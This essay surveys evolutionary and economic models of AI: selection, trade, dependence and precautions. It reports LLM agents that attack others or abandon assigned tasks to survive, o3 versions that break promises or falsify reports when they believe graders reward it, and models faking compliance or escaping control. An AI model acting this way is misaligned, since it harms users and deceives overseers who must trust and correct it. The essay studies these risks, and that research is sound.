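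Boudry also supports Séb Krier of Google, who criticised the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for assuming that capable AI must come as a unified entity with its own drives. The group answered that developers talk about what AI systems are motivated to do because this helps predict their behaviour. Both could be right, since describing an agent as trying to pass a test can help predict what it will do this afternoon even if it has no stable drives that last until next week.

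### Language models in a world of scarce food

For *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. In their version, a language model controlled each agent. Agents used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather food, share it, reproduce, or attack one another, and the researchers did not tell them to survive.

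When food was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared. When it was extremely scarce, agents running the strongest models attacked others in more than 80 percent of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. All of them complied until the route led through a deadly poison zone. Then only 33 percent did, and the rest gave up the task to avoid dying.

Selection can't explain this, because the models' weights didn't change. Instrumental convergence fits the killing for food but explains the treasure test less well, since survival there came at the expense of the agents' assigned task. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models picked up survival-oriented habits from their training text. People, who have evolved drives, wrote most of that text. LeCun and Zador's argument leaves out this route, by which a system with no evolutionary history can imitate the behaviour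 of evolved creatures.

The 80 percent figure depends heavily on the rules. The designers made attack one of a handful of possible actions, made killing a source of food, and described the situation in terms of energy and death. A model trained on many stories about starvation may simply be continuing one. An office agent that is short of compute has no option to kill another agent, and nobody tells it that it will die. Rerunning the experiment with "monthly quota" instead of "energy" and "end of session" instead of "death" would show how much of the effect came from the wording. The tendency to share less and take more as resources run short might carry over outside the experiment, since agents that work for different customers do sometimes draw on the same limited compute budget.

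### Selection inside a single model

Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is a kind of selection, but it acts on one model's responses rather than on a population of models.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation describes this process exactly. Each response is treated as an organism, and its fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait visible in the text, the transmission term is zero, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. All of the change in the trait's average therefore comes from the covariance between the trait and fitness.

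A trait can therefore spread even though the grader never checks for it. Soubki and colleagues compare this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, starting in 1959. Within a few generations, some had floppy ears and spotted coats. The foxes came from fur-farm stock that already had some of these traits, which weakens the example, but the mathematics doesn't depend on it.

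To test the idea, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. In runs with hints, each question included a hint from the user, and the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. They then gave each trained model 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with less accurate hints, or none, were hardly affected.

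A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model follows the hint in half of its responses and guesses among four options in the other half. If hints are right half the time, following them gives the correct answer 50 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. If a training step doubles the weight of every correct response, responses that follow the hint have an average weight of 1.5 and guesses 1.25, so the share that follow the hint rises from 50 to about 55 percent. If hints are right only 25 percent of the time, the average weights are equal and the share stays at 50 percent.

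"Hitchhiking" is a slightly misleading name for this result, because agreeing with the user was partly a cause of the reward. Agreement was not one of the grader's criteria, but it helped the model get answers right. Soubki and colleagues isolated pure hitchhiking in a simulation with 8,192 combinations of prompt and response. There, the trait had no effect on reward but tended to accompany good responses, and it still became more common. If no response had the trait to begin with, it could not spread, however strongly it would have been correlated with reward.

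The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related model from population genetics to forecast the effects of training. In this model, a behaviour's weight grows with each batch of training in proportion to π × *A*, where π is the share of responses that show the behaviour and *A* is how much better than average those responses score. If two behaviours score equally well, one that appears in half of all responses gains 500 times as much per batch as one that appears in one response in a thousand. The report compares predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs and finds this approach more accurate than its earlier method. A self-serving behaviour that a model almost never shows should therefore spread slowly at first, which gives developers some time to notice it.

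Rarity matters less if a behaviour earns reward on every kind of task. Suppose a model spends equal training time on each of 20 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in a twentieth of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader checks, and supplying it, can earn reward in all of it. With 200 kinds of task and the same total training, the general habit has 200 times the opportunity of any single trick. *Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a toy model, in which more varied training can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a fuller mathematical framework. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across environments,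 such as seeking reward.

But doing what the user asked also works across environments. If every grader were accurate, it would score as high as reward-seeking, and training would favor neither. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when graders are faulty. If 5 percent of tasks have a grader that marks good work wrong and accepts a cheat, a model that does whatever the grader rewards can score 100 percent, while an honest model scores 95.

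Automatic graders also reward different behaviour than people do. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a customer may give the next job to the agent that finished the last one, while a platform cuts off an agent that breaks its rules. In a sandbox, an automatic scorer may check only whether the agent finished the task, so it rewards the agent for carrying on even in situations where a person would want it to stop. If 80 percent of a model's training takes place in such sandboxes, 80 percent of its experience of those situations teaches it to carry on. Competition between developers could make this worse even without selection among AI systems, because automatic scoring is much cheaper than human judgement.

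### Models that work for the grader

When a grader rewards what the user wants, a model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves the user. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) changed what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the model is responding to what it believes each party wants, and the direction of the difference shows whose preference it follows.

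The team applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. The first tests used trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run, which makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

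The next test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

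Before it had read the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87 percent condition. Learning that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behaviour. Its good conduct in the 9 percent condition is therefore hard to rely on, because it seems to last only while the model believes the grader is scoring honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap in a second task, where a model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report.

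They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. On one style question, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

These experiments used models from a real training run, so they are better evidence about deployed AI than Tierra is. The main reservation is that these versions of o3 lacked the safety training that companies give their released models. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably remove the habit, because a model that correctly guesses what the safety graders reward will also score well on safety.

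Pleasing a grader is still an unusual kind of self-interest. A model that aims only for a high score on the current task gains nothing from surviving afterward, so it has no reason to copy itself or resist being replaced. It might still tamper with the grader or behave badly in situations that seem ungraded. The danger is greater if the model pleases its graders to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to its goals. The experiments can't distinguish these cases, since both kinds of model try to please the grader.

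Some evidence suggests that the habit stays within limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model readily cheated on tests, but it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. It agreed to such things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. This is reassuring for ordinary users but worrying for any setting that resembles a test, as many automated jobs do.

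Training can spread good traits by the same mechanism. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training for honesty, fairness and concern for people to its usual programme. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including ones for deception and cheating. But benchmarks are also graded, so a model that had only become better at recognising what graders reward might improve on many of them.

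Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, one of Højmark's co-authors, thinks that today's models mostly seek reward and are not secretly working towards a lasting goal. But he warns in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, that a model with a real long-term goal could behave exactly like one that is cheating on a test. He expects this ambiguity to become the central problem as developers train models on much longer tasks. If LeCun is right that a robot's reason to stay switched on ends when it delivers the coffee, a model with a months-long task will have a reason to stay on until that task is done.

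## Allowing for trade, ownership and dependence

A model working on a months-long task needs a sustained supply of compute, which it can take from someone else or pay for. Species such as squirrels and algae can't pay for resources because they have no property, prices, contracts or courts. In an economy, a newcomer that wants a resource usually has to offer the owner something in return, so the owner may end up better off.

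### Ecosystems and markets

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) compared biological ecosystems with markets because they wanted to build computer systems in which programs would evolve to solve problems. They asked which strategies can persist in each system once they are common. An animal can take another animal's flesh by force, so the strategies that last in nature are "teeth and armor". Teeth include anything that helps a predator, such as a cheetah's legs, and armour includes anything that helps its prey, such as a skunk's scent. The contest is wasteful even among plants. Trees build huge trunks only to get above their neighbours, while plants that cooperated could cover the ground with low growth and store the energy as sugar.

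In Miller and Drexler's idealised market, nobody can take anything without the owner's consent, forge money or use someone else's trademark. The strategy that lasts is to be productive as a seller and wary as a buyer. Unlike prey animals, which hide from predators, sellers advertise to attract consumers. They still compete fiercely with each other, but they do so by serving buyers better.

Miller and Drexler thought software could enforce these rules better than any police force. A computer can isolate programs so that one can reach another's data only by requesting it, and cryptography can protect money and trademarks. In their view, these measures would make it impossible for programs to steal. They also proposed a remedy for parasites like the one that arose in EURISKO, a program that evolved its own rules of thumb. One rule earned the top rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever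 rules the program rated highly. If rules had to pay for processor time in a currency they could not create, a group that only rewarded its own members would run out of money.

Real software has not always respected property rights. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's computers without paying or asking. Miller and Drexler also listed problems that secure property would leave unsolved, including fraud, monopoly and slumps. They saw no harm in bankruptcy, because a program isn't hurt when it goes broke. That reasoning works in a market that contains only programs, but people have to buy food and electricity in the same economy as AI.

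### What comparative advantage guarantees

The usual economic reason for optimism is comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work for which it gives up the least other output. For example, an AI instance and a person who can each produce engineering designs or carry out inspections could both gain by dividing the work this way, even if the AI is better at both tasks.

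| | Designs per hour | Inspections per hour | Designs given up for one inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI instance | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| Person | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The AI instance is better at both jobs, but it has to give up ten times as many designs as the person does to make one inspection. If they trade at two designs per inspection, the person can inspect for an hour and exchange the four inspections for eight designs, four times as many as the person could have made alone. The AI instance gives up eight designs for the four inspections, instead of the 20 it would have given up to do them itself.

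This shows that the person will have work, but not what the work will pay. No customer will pay a person more for four inspections than an AI system would charge. The AI instance does four inspections in 20 minutes, which costs 67 cents if its compute costs $2.00 an hour. The person needs an hour to do them, so they can earn at most 67 cents an hour, or about $1,300 for a 2,000-hour year. The economist Anton Korinek makes the general point in AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI* that the theory implies both sides can gain from exchange, but doesn't guarantee that the terms will be good enough to live on.

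The economics writer Noah Smith takes the optimistic side in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He notes that, so far, new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones. He mainly argues that compute will stay scarce, so using it for one job means giving up another. If an AI instance can produce 60 designs an hour and customers pay 50 cents for each, an hour of its time is worth $30. Using it for 20 minutes to do four inspections would then mean giving up $10 of design work. A person who can do four inspections an hour could therefore charge up to $10 an hour, or $20,000 a year. On this view, people have more room to do other work as AI's best work becomes more valuable.

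So a great deal depends on whether compute stays scarce. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that people can keep making more chips, whereas the supply of land is fixed. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace people in all kinds of work. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

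Here *L* is labour, including AI workers, *K* is physical capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, so it is proportional to *Y*/*L*.

Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies the workforce by 1,000 while everything else stays the same, wages fall to about 6 percent of their old level. If factories and roads also multiply by 1,000, wages fall by only half, and doubling *A* would make up the loss. A shortage of land alone therefore lowers wages slowly in this formula. Even if labour and capital grew a millionfold and technology did not improve, wages would still be a quarter of their old level. But the formula fixes land's share of income at a tenth however scarce land becomes, and wages would fall faster if that share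 rose.

Barnett expects new technology to keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever, because productivity cannot grow indefinitely. Growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more AI workers pushes wages down. Without AI, wages had a floor, because workers who could not afford food died and the survivors became scarcer. AI workers would remove that floor, since they could keep working for the cost of their energy. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance by 2125.

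He also lists things that could prevent this, such as laws that protect human workers, or customers' preference for dealing with a person. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses work that customers prefer a person to do, the "relational sector", as one thing that might stay scarce. This sector may well employ many people. *On comparative advantage and AGI* is less hopeful, noting that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

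### Owning the scarce resource

People can have income from property as well as wages. Suppose demand from AI pushed the yearly rent on farmland up to $35,000 a hectare, which is what solar panels could earn in the earlier example. A person whose food takes a fifth of a hectare to grow would then need land costing $7,000 a year. An inspector on $20,000 could afford it, but the one on $1,300 could not and would starve. Someone who owned the fifth of a hectare could grow food on it or collect the $7,000, so the rise in rent would make them richer.

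Horses owned nothing, so they had no income to fall back on when engines replaced them. Many people are in a better position because they own homes, land or shares, or are owed a pension. But these holdings are very unequal, and people who live entirely on wages would, like horses, have no income from property if AI replaced them.

Governments could spread the gains through taxes. According to the summary *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz argue that if a resource that nobody can reproduce limits growth, its owners will collect all the benefits of technological progress. Taxing those gains does little damage because the resource is still there afterwards. A government that took half of the $35,000 would have $17,500 to hand out, and nobody could respond by producing less land. A high tax on chip factories,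 by contrast, would probably mean fewer chips.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and intelligent machines alike, as populations that need resources and supply services. How many of each the economy supports depends largely on who holds the property rights. He also argues that an economy does not always need people as customers, since machines could produce entirely for other machines. That removes a safeguard from Miller and Drexler's design. They expected money to enter their market from human users, so that programs would have to please people to earn it. If programs earned most of their money from other programs, pleasing people would matter much less.

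For now AI systems own nothing, and the companies that run them collect their earnings. *AI rights for human safety*, which discusses a proposal to give AI systems legal rights, considers the worry that AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. How soon that could happen depends on the rate of return. Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all wealth and reinvest everything they earn, while people spend half of what they earn. At a 5 percent return, the AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 190 years. At a 20 percent return, it would take about 53 years. People's wealth would also grow, but they could still end up worse off if the price of land rose faster.

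All of this assumes somebody enforces the property rights. A landowner's title is worth $7,000 a year only if a court will uphold it against a rich or powerful opponent. Trade can therefore protect people while they control the courts and police, but it can't replace that control.

### Tyler Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen questioned Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AI over humans because it came without a formal model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution, he said a model should include two things: people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and they can offer AI systems contracts that reward good work, as employers do with staff.

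Cowen welcomed an early answer that October, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* by Ely and Szentes (2024). In its model, profit-seeking firms use AI that helps to produce and promote more AI. Machines that skew production towards making machines can then displace machines that serve customers efficiently. A mild example might be a purchasing agent that always recommends a few more purchasing agents than the firm needs. Unless AI is perfectly transparent, competition between firms doesn't solve the problem, and the only stable outcome leaves catastrophically little for people to consume.

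In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen suggested making expansion more expensive as the machines multiply, which would slow their growth. He also wanted people to have more options than destroying a misbehaving machine, which was all they could do in the draft he was discussing, as he understood it.

### How dependence could make AI helpful

In November 2026, Lo and Zhao modeled people as having more options. They started from Butler's conjecture that machines would treat people kindly while depending on them, and examined when selection would produce that result.

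The model divides time into cycles of training and deployment, each lasting between three months and a year. In each cycle, an AI instance either puts all its resources into producing more instances or spends a fraction *c* of those resources on something that benefits people. Lo and Zhao call the first choice self-directed and the second aligned. A lineage passes on its probability of helping, *f*, so *f* is the trait that evolves.

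In a normal cycle, helping only slows a lineage down. But with probability *p*, a cycle brings a shock that hits every instance of the lineage at once, such as a flaw in the shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. The instances then need to be restored. People restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their support. Instances may also be able to restore themselves, with a capacity *h* measured as a fraction of what people can provide.

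Helping therefore works like insurance. In one example, each cycle has a 2 percent chance of a shock, helping reduces growth by 5 percent, targeting is perfect, and instances cannot restore themselves. Over 50 cycles there will be about one shock. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the shock wipes it out. One that always helps gives up that 5 percent in each of the 49 normal cycles but gets every instance back after the shock. One that helps 40 percent of the time gives up only 2 percent in each normal cycle but loses 60 percent of its instances in the shock. It ends up 1.8 times as large as the lineage that always helps and 1.9 times as large as one that helps 10 percent of the time.

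If people give no rewards in normal cycles, selection favours this helpful share:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

A result below 0 means that the lineage never helps, and a result above 1 means that it always helps. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what a lineage can get without helping, either because people restore self-directed instances by mistake or because the instances restore themselves. The formula applies only if *s* is above one half, since otherwise helping brings no extra support.

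With a 2 percent shock rate and a 5 percent cost, *p*/*c* is 0.40. If AI can restore itself a fifth as well as people can, the second term under perfect targeting is 0.98 × 0.2, or 0.196, which leaves a helpful share of about 20 percent. That share falls quickly when people make mistakes.

| Targeting accuracy | Helpful share if AI cannot restore itself | Helpful share if AI restores itself a fifth as well as people do | Self-restoration, relative to people's, at which help ends |
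|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 20% | 41% |
| 90% | 28% | 3% | 23% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% | 4% |

Butler's conjecture is incomplete because dependence makes AI helpful only if people can tell which systems deserve their support. If their accuracy is below about 78 percent, selection does not favour any help, even from AI that depends on people completely.

Dependence can also fade. If a lineage can invest in its own backups, selection favours whichever gives more restoration for the same resources, backups or helping people, and the switch is sudden. If helping takes 5 percent of a lineage's resources and targeting is perfect, help stops as soon as putting that 5 percent into backups buys more restoration than people would provide. Growth in the AI population can also reduce help. If people can restore only a fixed total, doubling the population halves each instance's share, which raises *h*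 from 0.2 to 0.4 and cuts the helpful share from 20 percent to about 1 percent.

If people also reward the instances they judge helpful in normal cycles, selection favours helping all the time once the reward, multiplied by 2*s* − 1, at least matches the yield lost by helping. The reward must be 5 percent of an instance's normal yield if targeting is perfect, and 6.25 percent if it is 90 percent accurate. This matters more for AI in 2026 than the 40 percent result does, since customers already pay for AI services. But customers pay for what benefits them, and that can be bad for everybody else.

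### Whether that is enough for people to survive

AI systems may help people a little and still harm them overall. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful activity raises the growth rate of the human population, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects have no upper limit, people need a helpful share of at least:

harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

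If a unit of self-directed activity does as much harm as a unit of helpful activity does good, the required share of helpful activity is 50 percent, and a lineage at 40 percent falls short. If it does half as much harm, the required share drops to 33 percent, so a lineage at 40 percent meets it but one at 20 percent does not.

People can survive even if AI's helpful share is below the required level. If AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population restores fewer AI instances, so the AI population shrinks after each shock and people get a chance to recover. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, such an AI population can never drive people to extinction. But if AI can grow faster without human help than people would grow without AI, and its helpful share stays fixed below the required level, the human population declines towards zero.

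Luck can decide the outcome when people's capacity to restore AI grows with their own numbers. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random shocks. In 52 percent of them, the helpful share reached the required level within ten human generations. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. Another run had only one early shock, and the human population declined.

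Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of shock rates, costs, accuracies and required shares, with no self-restoration and no normal rewards. The helpful share was large enough in only 2.4 percent of them. A reward of 20 percent of normal yield raised the figure to 36 percent, and widespread, simultaneous failures of the model's most pessimistic assumptions raised it to 99.7 percent. These comparisons are more useful than the individual percentages, which aren't forecasts because the ranges were illustrative and nobody knows the true values.

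### What human control adds

People can also restrict the copying of AI systems they judge self-directed, but strong penalties can favour faked compliance. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping reduces an instance's growth by 10 percent, faking helpfulness by 15 percent, and escaping control by 20 percent, and evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. Real helpfulness is the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of an instance's copies. With a weaker penalty, ignoring people works best. With a 90 percent penalty, faking works best, because evaluators sometimes wrongly punish helpful instances and never catch the fakers.

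If the penalties end, people support all AI systems alike, and helping leaves a fully helpful lineage 5 percent smaller each cycle than it would otherwise be, its size relative to a self-directed lineage will fall to 8 percent of its starting value after 50 cycles without a shock. Fifty cycles may take only one human generation.

People also depend on AI. To control it, they have to keep some ability to manage without it, which holds them back whenever AI is working well. Suppose independence reduces a group's growth by 30 percent, and each generation has a 10 percent chance of an AI failure that only independent people withstand. In the model, selection then favours an independent share of one third, and a smaller share as AI becomes more reliable. If a fully independent society could impose a 50 percent penalty on AI, a society that is one third independent can impose about 17 percent.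 Even with perfect evaluation, that is enough to favour compliance if helping puts AI at a 5 percent disadvantage, but not a 20 percent one.

### Weak points in the model

The shock rate is the most important number and has the least evidence behind it. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that would eliminate every instance except those someone restored. An ordinary outage is much milder, because the developer keeps copies of the weights and restarts the service. The developer restarts it because customers pay, whether or not the model has benefited humanity.

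The 40 percent result also requires instances of one lineage to act independently, with some helping while others don't. This is an odd assumption, because copies with the same weights tend to behave alike in the same situation. If all the instances instead made the same choice in each cycle, and targeting were perfect, the example's numbers would imply a threshold at about 9 percent. Selection would favour always helping if AI's self-restoration were below that percentage of people's, and never helping if it were above.

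Selection in the model is also slow. After human control ended, Lo and Zhao's simulated populations typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to come close to the favoured share. At two cycles a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, whereas developers can retrain an AI model in a few weeks.

The human side of the model is even simpler. AI affects people only by changing how fast their population grows, and people inherit their habits of evaluating AI instead of learning them. The model has no wages, rents or land. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they left out an economic account of production and consumption, but without one their model can't represent the inspector who can't afford food. Their targeting and rewards do supply the first of Cowen's ingredients, since people favour the systems that please them, but the model still lacks contracts.

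### Could people and AI become one evolutionary unit?

Both partners gain in a mutualism, but each still reproduces separately, so either may do better by leaving. Some partnerships have become so close that neither partner can reproduce without the other. For example, animal and plant cells descend from a merger of two microbes, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy.

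Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute, argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that people and AI could merge in a similar sense without brain implants. He applies Lewontin's three conditions to pairs of a person and an AI system. The main obstacle is inheritance, because offspring pairs must resemble their parents. A law could bring this about by requiring every child to receive an AI device loaded with what the parents' devices had learned.

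An experiment with bacteria shows how selecting between partnerships can stop one partner from displacing the other. Rainey's colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which were identical except that the green ones grew faster. Every two days they chose 30 wells and used samples from each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds, as expected from competitive exclusion. When they chose the wells closest to an even mixture, both colours survived. This required the researchers to keep selecting wells, and laws would have to provide similar selection for partnerships between people and AI, at least at first.

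Rainey seems too quick to call such a merger "imminently realizable", though parents do, as Rainey notes, already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions. If people had a 20 percent chance each year of switching to an unrelated AI system, only about four in 1,000 would still have the inherited one after 25 years. Companies also send the same update to millions of devices, which removes differences between families' systems. An AI system may go through 50 cycles of training and deployment in one human generation, so whatever makes AI systems spread between families would have far more opportunity to shape them than inheritance would.

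*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a quicker route through companies. A firm could store its routines, training and ways of making decisions in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and hire people to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the firms that reproduce most reliably. Staff would then keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the system's routines.

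In September 2026 a working group of other researchers met at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, to discuss whether mergers of this kind are a useful way to think about people and AI. Its organisers included Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whose team had watched replicators emerge from random programs. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports that Google paid for part of the meeting and that the group plans a position paper. James Evans, another organiser, hopes the approach will help guide technology towards human prosperity and safety.

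Rainey is more worried. In his first paper he warns that a government or religious group could alter what parents' devices pass on to children. In the second he points out that the two microbes in the original merger became unequal partners. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondria and lost most of its genes. People could end up in the mitochondria's position, essential to the partnership but not in charge of it, even though they created AI.

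## Choosing precautions that match the model

Governments and companies have to choose precautions before anyone knows which comparison fits AI best. Someone who sees AI as a potential invader will want to stop it from escaping, while someone who sees it as a trading partner will care more about courts and contracts.

| If AI is like | Main precautions | Evidence that would justify them | Cost if the comparison is wrong |
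|---|---|---|---|
| An invasive species | Prevent escapes and detect them early | Copies that keep running after their owners stop paying, or tests that suggest a reproduction number near one | The public loses access to useful models, and a few companies keep them |
| A domesticated population | Control who copies AI systems and what people select them for | Harmful traits that become more common as people choose among variants | Developers track lineages while the harmful traits come from training |
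| A trading partner | Enforce property rights and reward AI systems that help people | AI systems that hold resources and respond to incentives over long periods | AI systems gain legal powers that people can't easily take back |
| An ordinary technology | Set product rules and strengthen whatever AI might damage | Harms that come from defects or misuse and end when a company withdraws the product | Nobody is ready for copies that survive a recall |

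Much of today's AI belongs in the last row. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Independent hospital trials would catch a failure like that, and designing them doesn't require ecology. Regulators can use different rows for different systems, since a sepsis tool and an agent that rents its own servers pose different risks.

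### Rules for copying, inheritance and selection

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to stay in charge of breeding AI systems. They propose three kinds of rule in the abstract of their April paper, which The Living Library reprints. The Brighter Side of News gives some of the details.

One kind of precaution restricts replication by requiring human approval before an AI system deploys itself or sets itself up on new hardware. Of their proposals, this would probably sacrifice the least usefulness, because few customers need an agent that can do either. Boudry, who thinks the danger is further off, also wants limits on self-replicating agents.

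Another kind of precaution treats model variants as genetic material. An adapter is a small file that changes a model's behaviour, and a merge combines the weights of several models. Either can carry a trait from one lineage into another, so developers would record where each came from and someone would review it before use. At one hour per model, reviewing every model in Laufer and colleagues' Hugging Face study would take 930 people a full year.

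The remaining rules change what people select for. Developers would routinely test systems for deception, so that deceptive variants would be copied less often. The tests would have to be accurate, because in Lo and Zhao's model harsh penalties can favour systems that fake compliance. The scientists also want licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further, saying that human control of AI reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete", because anything less selects for escape. This overstates the case, because imperfect control can work if it keeps the reproduction number of escaped copies well below one. If 1,000 copies escape and security teams hold that number at 0.5, the copies will produce about 1,000 more before they die out. If one new copy in a million has a change that lets it evade removal,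 the chance that such a copy ever appears is about 0.1 percent. With a reproduction number of 0.99, the escaped copies would produce 99,000 more, and the chance would be about 9 percent. Absolute control would require authority over every computer that can run an open-weight model, which no government has.

### Checking an ordinary agent

Rana and Singh object that regulators can't apply such rules until they can tell which systems need them. Besides checks on the five properties listed earlier, they want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges and settings. An agent would have to meet these conditions before release:

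- It cannot obtain cloud computing by itself.
- It cannot deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant carries a digital signature, and the developer can revoke it.
- It runs in a sandbox, isolated from other systems.
- An independent log records its riskiest actions.
- It passes shutdown tests, which the developer sets in advance, under conditions unlike its training.

Rana and Singh call these thresholds, but they don't give numbers or say how many of the five properties should trigger them. This matters, for example, for a shop's customer-service agent that answers emails, pays refunds of up to $50 and saves notes for later agents to read.

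| Property | The shop's agent | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Creates instances | Starts up to ten helpers, which stop at closing time | Partly |
| Passes on changes | Later agents read its notes | Yes |
| Produces variants | Agents write new notes and edit old ones | Yes |
| Some variants do better | The shop's software shows agents the notes with the best customer ratings more often | Yes |
| Acts on the world | Sends emails and pays small refunds, but can't rent servers | Partly |

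The agent has all five properties at least in part, yet it can't spread beyond the shop. The collection of notes is what evolves. Suppose one note tells agents to pay refunds without asking for a receipt, and it satisfies 90 percent of customers, while the other notes satisfy 80 percent. If the software shows notes in proportion to their ratings, and the lenient note starts with 10 percent of uses, it will have 54 percent after 20 weeks. The shop will lose money to fraud, although nobody chose that policy. It can reverse the trend by subtracting the cost of refunds from each note's score, a small example of changing what is selected for. Lineage records would also help staff find and delete later notes that agents had copied from the bad one.

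The agent meets the first condition for release because it can't rent servers. If the shop gave it a credit card and a cloud account, that change would matter more than everything else in the table. Counting the properties is therefore a poor way to judge danger, and the ability to obtain compute should get far more weight than the rest.

### Why late eradication usually fails

Governments have long experience with the precautions in the first row. The *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), from the government of Victoria, Australia, gives typical returns for each dollar spent at different stages of an invasion.

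| Stage | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Preventing arrival | $100 |
| Eradicating a few small populations | $25 |
| Containing a spreading species | $5–10 |
| Protecting valued places from a widespread species | $1–5 |

The *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020–2030* repeats these ratios but labels them "indicative only". That caution is sensible, because money spent keeping out a species that would have died out anyway brings no return. Releasing natural enemies of weeds that are already widespread is an exception to the pattern, and has returned about $23 per dollar in Australia since 1903.

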